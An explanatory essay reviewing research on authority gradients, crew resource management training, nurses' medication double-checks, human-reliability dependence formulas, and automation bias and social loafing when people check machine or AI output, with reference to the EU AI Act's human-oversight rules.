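The hospital effects are differences between average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.25 means the average trained person did better than about 89% of untrained people, and an effect of 0.22 means the average trained person did better than about 59%.

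CRM's popularity is weak evidence that it works. In the Navy's survey, respondents agreed that CRM was helping performance and safety in 83% of more than 51,000 responses. But 85% of the answers to all the survey's questions were positive, so CRM was no more popular, on average, than the survey's other topics.

The large effects on behaviour are the best evidence that CRM works, but they may overstate how much behaviour changes on ordinary flights. Researchers often observe crews soon after a course and in a simulator, where the crews know someone is watching. Many studies also left out the figures needed to calculate an effect, and those that reported them may not be typical. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), which reviewed 28 evaluations without relying on such calculations, found mixed results for both learning and behaviour.

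Helmreich and colleagues report that observers on ordinary flights saw the desired changes in behaviour when airlines combined the course with simulator sessions and regular refreshers. They also surveyed pilots several years after their first course and found that acceptance of its basic ideas had declined, even among those who had taken refreshers.

"Behaviour" in these studies also covers much more than challenging a captain. A crew can improve its score by giving better briefings or sharing out the work more sensibly, so the average effect could be large even if there is a much smaller change in how often first officers tell captains to go around.

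Some pilots' attitudes were worse after the training, which Helmreich and colleagues called a boomerang effect. On questions about the captain's responsibilities, the ones closest to the authority gradient, it affected 2.6% of 1,371 people at one airline and 13.9% of 882 in a US Air Force transport command. Some of this may be chance, since people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice. But those whose attitudes worsened also rated the course as less useful and said they were less likely to change their behaviour. If they included the most domineering captains, the training did not work on the people who most needed it.

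### Why accident rates don't settle it

Airline flying has become much safer since 1979, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from CRM. Over the same decades, airlines also gained better simulators, more reliable engines and automatic warnings of high ground and nearby aircraft. Nearly every airline pilot now takes CRM courses, so there is no untrained group to compare them with.

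Accidents are also too rare to show whether the training works at a single airline. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and one serious accident per million flights would expect 2.5 accidents in five years, or 1.25 if CRM halved the rate. Five years without an accident would be weak evidence that the training worked, because the chance of that is about 8% with no improvement and still only about 29% with the rate halved.

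O'Connor and colleagues had a larger sample from the Navy, with 238 serious mishaps to fighters and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. They simulated how much the yearly numbers would vary if the underlying rate had stayed constant, and found that the real numbers did not vary significantly more than that. This was true both for all mishaps and for those in which investigators had found a CRM failure.

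This study can't show that CRM training fails to prevent accidents, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The Navy had introduced the training about a decade before the data begin, so the study compares trained crews with other trained crews. It could also have missed a moderate improvement, because it covered only about 22 mishaps a year, divided between two kinds of aircraft. During the period, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq changed how crews trained, and new aircraft arrived. Of two earlier Navy studies, one reported a fall in mishaps caused by crew error and the other found no effect.

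Bad outcomes are more common in hospitals than in aviation, so the effects of crew resource management (CRM) training might be easier to detect there. However, Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, called the hospital research inconclusive because the studies were weakly designed and seldom observed staff directly. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, a later review, rates several CRM studies that mainly measured how capable or confident staff felt as low quality. *Does classroom-based crew resource management training have an effect on attitudes*, a study of doctors and nurses, cites research that found better patient outcomes, including fewer deaths. But when O'Dea and colleagues combined the studies available up to 2013, they could not establish an effect on patients.

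### Can the gradient be too flat?

Even if steep gradients are dangerous, removing them altogether could waste the captain's expertise, as well as cause the confusion over who does what that Cortés and Albright describe. In the earlier example, the captain was right on 95% of judgements and the first officer on 85%. If the captain always gave way to objections, the pair would be right only 85% of the time, which is worse than the captain alone. The pair does best if the first officer raises every serious doubt and the captain weighs the reasons before deciding, which is possible only if one of them has the final say.

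The last seconds at Sioux City show why that can matter. The aircraft was flying at 215 knots and descending at 1,620 feet per minute. Haynes and the first officer both called for less power. According to the Deseret News' *Pilots disagreed seconds before crash, tape shows*, Fitch told Haynes that closing the throttles would take away their ability to steer, and believed he had added power just before they hit the ground. He may have been right, and a crew with a steeper authority gradient might never have heard his reason. But there was no time to discuss it, so Fitch in effect made the decision because he held the throttles.

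A moderate authority gradient can leave the final decision with the captain while the first officer is free to object to anything. The go-around rule goes further by letting either pilot stop a landing, though only the captain can decide what to do next. The rule works well when one option is clearly safer, but it would not have helped at Sioux City, where going around was hardly possible.

### The rules in 2026

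Inspectors at first urged airlines to adopt CRM training, which is now compulsory. US rules have required it for airline pilots since 1998 and for the crews of charter and small commuter aircraft since 2013. Since 2023, US airlines have also had to train new captains in leadership and mentoring. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues write in *Whither CRM?* (2026) that the law now requires CRM training for both flight and cabin crew. European regulators added resilience and how to handle sudden surprise to the syllabus in 2015, and Britain's aviation authority substantially rewrote its handbook for instructors in 2023.

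Aviation authorities list the topics a course must cover but say little about what to teach on each. This lets an airline fit the course to its own crews, if it has the time and expertise. Pollitt and colleagues, several of whom are airline captains and CRM trainers, describe complaints that many courses have become a "checkbox" exercise of recycled slides or solitary e-learning. An online module may explain why a first officer should speak up, but it gives no practice in speaking up to a captain.

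They also cite Perkins and colleagues, who found that many first officers still hesitate to speak up when the captain has not made it feel safe. Perkins and colleagues argue that current courses give captains too few practical ways to create that sense of safety. Pollitt and colleagues expect future courses to also teach pilots to challenge AI systems and check the systems' output before accepting it.

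## Does a countersignature stop a senior person's mistake?

Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether junior people stop a senior person's mistake when it can't take effect without them. If a doctor orders the wrong dose, the nurse can prevent harm by not giving it, whereas an aircraft keeps descending if the first officer says nothing. Many hospitals also require a second nurse to check the dose and sign for it. Even so, nurses often fail to stop the mistake. Deference explains some of these failures, but others occur between nurses of equal rank because of how the second nurse carries out the check.

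### The doctor on the telephone

The best-known experiment dates from 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, Charles Hofling and colleagues had a researcher telephone 22 nurses on night duty, one at a time. The caller said he was "Dr Smith" from the psychiatry department and asked the nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. He then told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg, saying that he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

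The nurses had several reasons to refuse. They had never met Dr Smith, hospital rules forbade telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. The label also gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Even so, 21 of the 22 went to give the drug, and a hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient. (Astroten was a sugar pill that the researchers had invented.)

Obedience explains only part of what happened, although people usually cite this as a study of obedience. In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, trusting the senior person's expertise as the first officer at Lubbock did. Fear may also have contributed, since the nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused.

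Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. These were different people with nothing at stake, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much nurses overestimate their willingness to refuse. But it is a good reason not to rely on co-signers' assurances that they would stand firm.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another order for an overdose, and only two prepared to give it. The difference from the earlier study is far too large to be chance, even with so few nurses. But three things had changed: the caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew of, the drug was the familiar sedative Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues.

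Because all three changed at once, nobody can say how much each one mattered. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, emphasises the conversations with colleagues in its teaching account. The doctor's name seems the least likely explanation, since a familiar name should make an order more believable, although it also gave the nurses someone they could ring back. Knowing the drug and talking to colleagues both gave the nurses a way to judge the order without relying on the caller's word, and a nurse who has handled Valium for years can tell that a dose is too high without reading the label.

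The figure of 21 out of 22 comes from an experiment in which the nurse knew nothing about the drug, could not easily verify the caller and was under pressure to be quick, so it is not a general rate at which nurses obey bad orders. The two experiments are also about sixty and fifty years old, and many hospitals now have electronic orders and pharmacists who check them.

### Wrong orders in the simulator

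More recent experiments use simulated emergencies, in which a senior doctor makes mistakes on purpose and researchers record what the others do.

Of the studies, *Do Residents and Nurses Communicate Safety Relevant Concerns?* best separates noticing a problem from speaking up about it. It tested 59 physicians and 18 nursing staff as they helped a senior anaesthetist they already knew to anaesthetise a patient quickly. On the researchers' instructions, the anaesthetist created seven critical situations, ignoring national recommendations and the hospital's own procedures and ordering two potentially fatal drugs.

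Participants recognised the danger in 66% of the situations that called for someone to speak, but challenged the anaesthetist in only 28%. Even when they noticed a problem, they usually kept quiet. They spoke up about 42% of the time if the 28% refers to all those situations, or 28% of the time if it refers only to the ones they recognised. Many of the challenges were also weak, since 35% were oblique and in another 25% the speaker raised the problem and then dropped it.

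When the researchers asked people why they had said nothing, 37% had no answer. In 35% of cases, they had noticed that the plan conflicted with what they knew but decided not to mention it. Only 12% cited the anaesthetist's authority, and 8% said that senior doctors broke the procedures every day anyway. Authority may have mattered more than they reported, because people don't always know why they stayed silent. Routine rule-breaking is a different problem, because someone who sees it every day has no reason to treat one more breach as a warning.

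When participants could fix a problem without speaking, 65% of them did. This is mildly encouraging for sign-off rules, because withholding a signature is a quieter way to object than telling a superior that they are wrong. But someone will usually ask why the signature is missing, and the co-signer will then have to explain the objection anyway.

*Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017) tested whether teams would carry out a wrong order from a senior physician. Forty-eight teams were treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat when an actor playing the physician walked in and ordered procainamide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. The order could take effect only if the team prepared and gave the drug, and half the teams did.

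Teams were more likely to follow the order if they challenged it poorly or if the actor was more domineering. The link with the actor's manner is hard to interpret because the researchers did not assign it at random, and a team that gave in quickly may have brought out a different performance from one that argued. The rate of compliance also varied between hospitals, which suggests that local habits matter.

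Two other experiments tested the effect of hierarchy more directly. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) randomly assigned 34 trainee anaesthetists to work with either a strict consultant (a fully qualified senior hospital doctor) or an open, inclusive one during an airway emergency. The consultant, who was in on the experiment, made clearly wrong decisions that gave each trainee four chances to object. The researchers scored each trainee's best attempt on a scale whose lower levels cover hints, questions and suggestions. The median was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but a study of 34 people could easily miss a modest effect. Even with the open consultant, the typical trainee fell short of a direct challenge.

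In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most trainees complied, and most did not question the order even when the researchers had set up a non-hierarchical team.

This result is weaker evidence of deference than it looks. *Potential confounder in the ethical dilemma of challenging authority* (2013), a letter to the journal, objected that such a transfusion is an ethical dilemma in itself. A trainee might have given the blood to keep the patient from dying, no matter who ordered the transfusion. The experiment by Delaloye and colleagues doesn't have this problem, since nobody has a moral reason to give an infant the wrong drug dose.

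Students did better in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021). Trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics assisted an actor playing a senior doctor, who repeatedly failed to put a breathing tube into a mannequin while the simulated patient's condition became dangerous. The researchers counted only direct challenges, such as saying that the doctor was causing harm and had to stop. According to Simply Psychology, 38 of the 59 students (64%) made one. Half the students also had a distressed relative at the bedside, and they challenged the doctor more often than the others, although the researchers had expected them to be more obedient.

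The students faced a single, obvious danger that kept getting worse, whereas the staff working with the familiar anaesthetist faced a series of separate mistakes. The students had also practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier, which may have helped. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that trainees who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than trainees with only general teamwork training, the kind that hospitals borrowed from airlines.

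The rates varied across these experiments, as expected given how much the situations differed, but in all of them a substantial share of trained people let a senior colleague's serious mistake stand. Making the junior person's action necessary prevented some of the errors, but in Delaloye's experiment half the teams still gave the drug as wrongly ordered.

### Calculating alone, or hearing the answer first

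Most medication double-checks involve two nurses, often of similar rank, so they show what can go wrong even when neither nurse has much reason to fear the other.

Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 180 mg. The syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, so the right amount is 7.5 ml. A nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg, works out a dose of 315 mg and draws up 13.1 ml. If she asks a colleague, "Can you check 315 mg for me? That's 13.1 ml," the colleague can correctly confirm that 315 divided by 24 is 13.1 and sign, and the child will still get nearly twice the proper dose.

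This is called a primed check because the second nurse hears the answer before looking. In an independent check, she starts from the chart without knowing the first nurse's result. She works out 7.5 ml, looks at the syringe and sees that something is wrong.

Working separately helps only if the two nurses have different information to compare. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) define a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. If the chart wrongly gives the child's weight as 21 kg, two nurses who calculate separately from it will both arrive at 13.1 ml. To catch the error, a nurse would have to weigh the child again or notice that the child looks too small. The pilots at Tenerife may have been in a similar position, since both had heard the same ambiguous clearance.

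Primed checks were far more common than independent ones in the hospital where researchers have counted them most carefully. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these and explained in detail that the second nurse must work independently. The nurses double-checked 93% of these doses, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review that draws on this study, concludes that primed checks tend to confirm what the first nurse expected.

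The double-checks made no detectable difference. Among doses that required one, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for mistimed doses. The comparison is imprecise because nurses skipped or failed to complete the check for only 231 doses. The checks could have reduced the odds of an error by as much as a third, or slightly increased them.

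The policy did not require a double-check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of them. In this group, errors were less common with a check, at 29 per 100 doses compared with 37 without one. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses may check more carefully when they have asked for help because they are unsure than when a rule requires a signature. But the nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful in general.

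An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, explains how a rule can produce this result. The hospital required two registered nurses to "sign for" each drug, and nurses found that a primed check was the quickest way to get the second signature. The researchers called the process "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and often knew the drug and the patient. One said of a dose she had given for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

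A nurse who has confirmed hundreds of correct doses has had little practice at finding a wrong one, and the wrong one will look much like the rest. A former hospital researcher recalls the "goldfish check" in Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*. One nurse holds up a bag of clear fluid across the room, and another agrees that it's saline. The name comes from a joke that, from that distance, the second nurse could confirm only that the bag had no goldfish in it. The same researcher watched a deputy ward sister follow every procedure in the morning and then, after lunch, dismiss a colleague who wanted a second check. Observers may therefore see more careful checking than usually takes place.

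People can also check the wrong step. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, found 29 drug errors that a double-check could have intercepted, none of which was caught. In 14 cases the nurses checked a different step from the one that had gone wrong.

### Do independent checks work better?

Until recently there was little evidence either way. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of which reported separating independent checks from primed ones. It concluded the evidence was not enough to say that two nurses do better than one.

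One of the better studies, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), was a randomised simulation. Seven of 21 pairs who had to double-check noticed that a dose was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with two of 22 pairs who did not have to double-check. The double-check helped, but two-thirds of the pairs who did it still missed the error. In some cases the first nurse had doubts and the second wrongly reassured her, as the captain at Tenerife did with his flight engineer.

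A more recent trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), compared single checks with independent double-checks in 41 simulations. In each, two nurses from children's hospitals prepared and gave drugs using both methods, in random order. The researchers had planted errors for them to find. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. The double-checks took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

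The whole gain came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% with a double-check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a double-check, though that drop could have been due to chance. These newer nurses also did worse as the first of two checkers than alone, which the researchers attributed to social loafing (putting in less effort when someone else shares the job).

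This is the best evidence that an independent second check catches more errors. One nurse alone missed 33.7% of the errors, while pairs missed 22%. If the two nurses' mistakes were unrelated, the pairs would have missed only about 11% (0.337 × 0.337), so keeping two people from sharing their answers evidently doesn't make their mistakes unrelated.

### Putting a number on dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents met this problem decades ago. If one operator checks another's work, multiplying their error rates makes the plant look safer than it is. To correct for this, Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* defines five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. An analyst chooses a level by considering, for example, how closely two tasks are related and how soon one follows the other.

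N is the share of errors a checker would miss when working alone. Each level has a formula for the share the checker will miss when the proposer has already made the error. The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which the proposer is wrong once in 100 decisions and N is 0.1.

| Dependence | Share of errors the checker misses | Result if N = 0.1 | Decisions that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
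| Zero | N | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | about 1 in 690 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | about 1 in 440 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | about 1 in 180 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The formulas treat high dependence as if the checker went along with the first person half the time and checked properly the other half. Under moderate dependence, the checker goes along one time in seven. Under complete dependence, the checker always goes along, so the signature adds no protection against the first person's mistakes.

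In the example, moving from zero to high dependence lets through more than five times as many errors, although the checker's skill hasn't changed. A more skilled checker wouldn't help much under high dependence. If training cut N from 0.1 to 0.01, errors would fall only from about 1 in 180 to about 1 in 200, because the checker would still go along half the time. With zero dependence, the same training would cut errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

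Adding more checkers can disappoint for the same reason. The Human Reliability article repeats a story about a site where something kept going wrong, so the managers added another check each time until they had seven. Everyone did the checks together, and each person probably assumed that one of the others was looking properly. (The writer admits that the number may grow with each telling.)

The handbook's figures of one in seven and one in two are judgements, not measurements of how often people defer, and analysts also use judgement to choose between the levels. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the values had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years, although the handbook itself recommended revising them.

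Yang and Park made a first attempt to replace them with data from student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated how much failing at the first raised the chance of failing at the second, on a scale where the handbook's high dependence is 50%. Their estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, each based on only one or two students who failed at both actions. The estimates also concern one person's successive actions, so they are weak evidence about a second person checking the first.

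The nurses' trial comes closer. Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of the errors. With that value of N, high dependence predicts that a pair will miss 22.5%, and the pairs missed 22.3%. The close match is partly luck, because the trial's figures are uncertain enough that moderate dependence could also be right.

Even if high dependence is the right description, it needn't mean that the nurses deferred to each other. Some of the planted errors were probably hard for anyone to spot, so both nurses would tend to miss the same ones. Social loafing would also lower the pair's score. The formulas assume that the first person is just as careful when someone else will check the work, so they can't represent what may have happened to the newer nurses, who did slightly worse with a second checker than alone.

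## Do two people catch a machine's error better than one?

In most experiments, two people caught about as many of a machine's errors as one person did alone. Both tend to trust the machine, and each tends to leave some of the checking to the other. Most of these experiments paired students of equal standing, so fear of a superior can't explain much of the result.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

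Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence, leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. They make a commission error when they follow the system's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite other evidence that it is wrong. If an AI system screens payments for fraud, a co-signer makes an omission error by approving a fraudulent payment because no warning appeared, and a commission error by blocking a legitimate payment because of a false warning.

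*Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on four years of research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were.

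The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the map or gauges would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. So people can doubt a machine in general and still not check it. Relying on the aid also usually helped, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

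### Adding a co-pilot

Skitka then tested whether a second person would catch these errors. This time 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the researchers randomly chose one student as the pilot, who held the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other was the co-pilot. Both had to watch for events, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

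Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared pairs with individuals in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either.

This result rules out a large benefit from the co-pilot, but not a small one. If one person misses 1.85 of six events, or 31%, and a second person's misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, a drop from 1.85 to 0.6 would very probably have been statistically significant. A difference of half an error could easily have gone undetected, and readers can't check for one because Skitka's report gives only the combined averages.

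The experiment may also have made the co-pilots less useful than real ones. They were busy with arithmetic and could help only by speaking to the pilot. They had to be quick, because a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded.

Skitka also tried three kinds of training.

| What the researchers told participants | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
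| You must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| You must check, because people tend to over-rely on such aids and make these two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a significant difference. It cut commission errors by about a third, though people who had heard it still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, which had no significant effect.

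None of the training reduced omission errors. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid has missed. First officers have a similar problem when a captain fails to go around.

European law relies partly on the kind of awareness that Skitka tried to create through training. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, suppliers must provide high-risk AI systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that awareness will help more with wrong recommendations than with problems the system fails to flag.

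### What the pilots' experiments add

NASA ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots in a flight simulator, and automation bias persisted there too. All the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the experiment shows that two professionals can still make these errors together, but not whether they make fewer than one professional would.

In an earlier experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make professional pilots more careful by holding some of them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more inclined to say they feel accountable.

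Pilots in that experiment also tended to "remember" indications that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A co-signer who remembers checking the evidence could be wrong for the same reason.

### Leaving it to the other person

Social loafing, or making less effort when others share the job, affects watching as well as physical work. In one experiment Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

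Skitka's crew experiment can't show whether the pairs were loafing, because the researchers did not record how often each person checked the instruments. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) did record participants' checks. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another and announced what it would do. To check a diagnosis, participants had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. Meanwhile, they had to order chemicals and change coolant.

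Some participants did all this alone. Others had a partner behind a partition who checked the same diagnoses, and the researchers told them that only the team's result would count. The partners could not talk or see each other's checks.

Over about 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked an average of 112.3 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner fully checked 84.6. The gap widened over time, as those working alone checked slightly more and those with a partner slightly less.

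Pairs checked an average of 125.0 diagnoses, counting each one that at least one partner checked, which was not significantly more than people working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person, but their results fit equally well with loafing canceling only part of it. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. By this estimate, loafing removed about half the expected gain, and the experiment was too small to show whether the remaining gain was real.

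The automation in this study never made a mistake, so the study measured checking rather than errors caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the checking and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

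If sharing the job lowers each person's detection rate by 25%, most of the benefit of adding a second person can disappear, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone working alone finds 80% of failures. Two people who each find 80%, and whose misses are unrelated, together find 96%. If sharing the job cuts each person's rate by a quarter, to 60%, together they find 84%, which is barely better than one person working alone.

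Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied the guarding of nuclear sites. If each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but large enough teams do worse.

Cymek (2018) also found a remedy. Some of the people who shared the task expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and the pairs then did have an advantage over individuals. This is the most useful result in this research because it shows that the participants were able to check properly and did so when they expected someone to look at their individual results.

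This seems to conflict with the pilots' experiment, in which holding people accountable had no significant effect. But those pilots were flying alone and had no partner to leave the checking to. Individual feedback may restore the effort people withhold when they share a job, without correcting the automation bias that affects them even when they work alone.

According to Susan Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, Cymek told a journalist that two pilots monitoring a dashboard "each reduce their effort". That may be true, but Cymek's experiments didn't test pilots. Airline pilots know each other's duties, can talk, and will be on board if something goes wrong, whereas the participants in the 2016 study sat in silence on either side of a partition with nothing at stake.

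### Coming second to a reliable checker

Co-signers usually check after someone else has finished, and they often know how good that person's work has been. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a 2022 study of this arrangement by Cymek and Manzey, in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the people checking second found that the first person made almost no errors, they checked less and less over time. They then missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

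If the first checker lets through one defect in 1,000, the second can work carefully all day and find nothing. A better first checker gives the second less reason to look, so the second may not be paying attention when a defect gets through.

*Lean back or lean in?* reports an experiment in which the first checker was a robot. Forty-two students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and students had to move a small window across each one to see it clearly, which let the researchers record how much of the board they had uncovered. Half the students worked alone. The others believed that they were double-checking the work of an industrial robot arm, and saw red marks wherever it had supposedly found a defect. (The robot only pretended to inspect anything.)

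The robot marked the first 240 images perfectly but missed five defects in the last 80. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2.

The students with the robot did not appear to be slacking. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that students who worked with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. They compare this with a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice it was wrong for the situation.

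Calling this social loafing goes a little beyond the evidence, since loafing means reduced effort and the measured effort was the same in both groups. The students with the robot had seen every defect marked for three-quarters of the session, so they had good reason to expect no unmarked ones, while the students working alone had been finding defects throughout. People are poor at spotting things that seldom occur, whether or not they share the job. The result is also statistically borderline. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07.

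In an earlier experiment, people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. Their speed and accuracy were about the same in each case, although those working with the robot tended to report less effort.

Even an inattentive second checker can be worth having when the first is good. By design, the robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students added 3.3. Together they found about 98%, compared with about 80% for a student working alone. About 1.7 defects escaped both checks, but only about 0.8 would have if the students had been as attentive as those working alone.

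### Talking it over, or checking separately

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested groups whose members could discuss what they saw, unlike the partners in the chemical-plant study. Online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from COMPAS, an algorithm that some US states have used for this purpose. The study compared 93 individuals with 92 groups. The groups were meant to have three members each, who had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

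Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and were no more accurate overall. Judging by the chat logs, one reason may be that members sometimes used the algorithm's answer to break ties when they disagreed. Those disagreements might otherwise have led them to question the algorithm, which was right in only 57% of these cases. Groups whose members had judged defendants differently beforehand relied on it less but were no more accurate.

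McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed the evidence from outside healthcare. They found nine studies, and two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. The studies covered aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search, and most were of fair quality. They probably include some of the experiments described above, so the review is only partly new evidence.

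The result was more favourable in the 2026 trial with nurses, where pairs who checked independently caught more errors than nurses working alone. The trial shows that a second person can help, but the errors were in drug preparation, not a machine's output, and the checkers were professionals doing a familiar job.

Checking independently may matter more than simply having a second checker. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (2025), McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. But everyone had a partner, so the study doesn't show that either kind of pair was better than one person.

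The AI Act takes a similar approach to remote biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification by such a system until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. "Separately" is probably the most important word in the rule, because two officers who look at the same match on the same screen, each knowing that the other will also sign, could easily loaf as Cymek's participants did.

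None of these recent studies compares one person with two in catching a modern AI system's mistakes. The aids in Skitka's and Cymek's experiments gave short messages about gauges and chemicals, without the explanations or arguments that a current AI system can produce.

Recent work suggests people still miss such a system's failures. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 doctors and final-year medical students with a diagnostic AI that became steadily less accurate. Only 12.5% reported noticing. Each participant worked alone, though, so we don't know whether a colleague would have helped.

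There is also early evidence on whether people loaf when their partner is an AI system. *Idle Minds*, a set of experiments on teams of people and AI, found that the effect varied with the conditions. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with a generative AI. One member reported less loafing with a "roundtable" layout than with two other layouts, and the other member reported no significant difference. These were questionnaire answers, so they don't show whether anyone caught more errors.

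The size of the loafing effect outside the laboratory is also uncertain. *Lean back or lean in?* suggests it could be larger in real workplaces, because people in experiments assume someone is observing them. But professionals have more to lose than students if an error gets through.

### Is the co-signer loafing or deferring?

Loafing and deference can both lead a co-signer to approve a bad decision. Suppose an AI system proposes paying a supplier whose bank details changed last week, and two finance officers must approve the payment. A loafing officer signs without opening the file, assuming the other has checked it. An officer who defers notices the new bank details but signs anyway, because the system rates the payment as safe or the chief executive wants it made.

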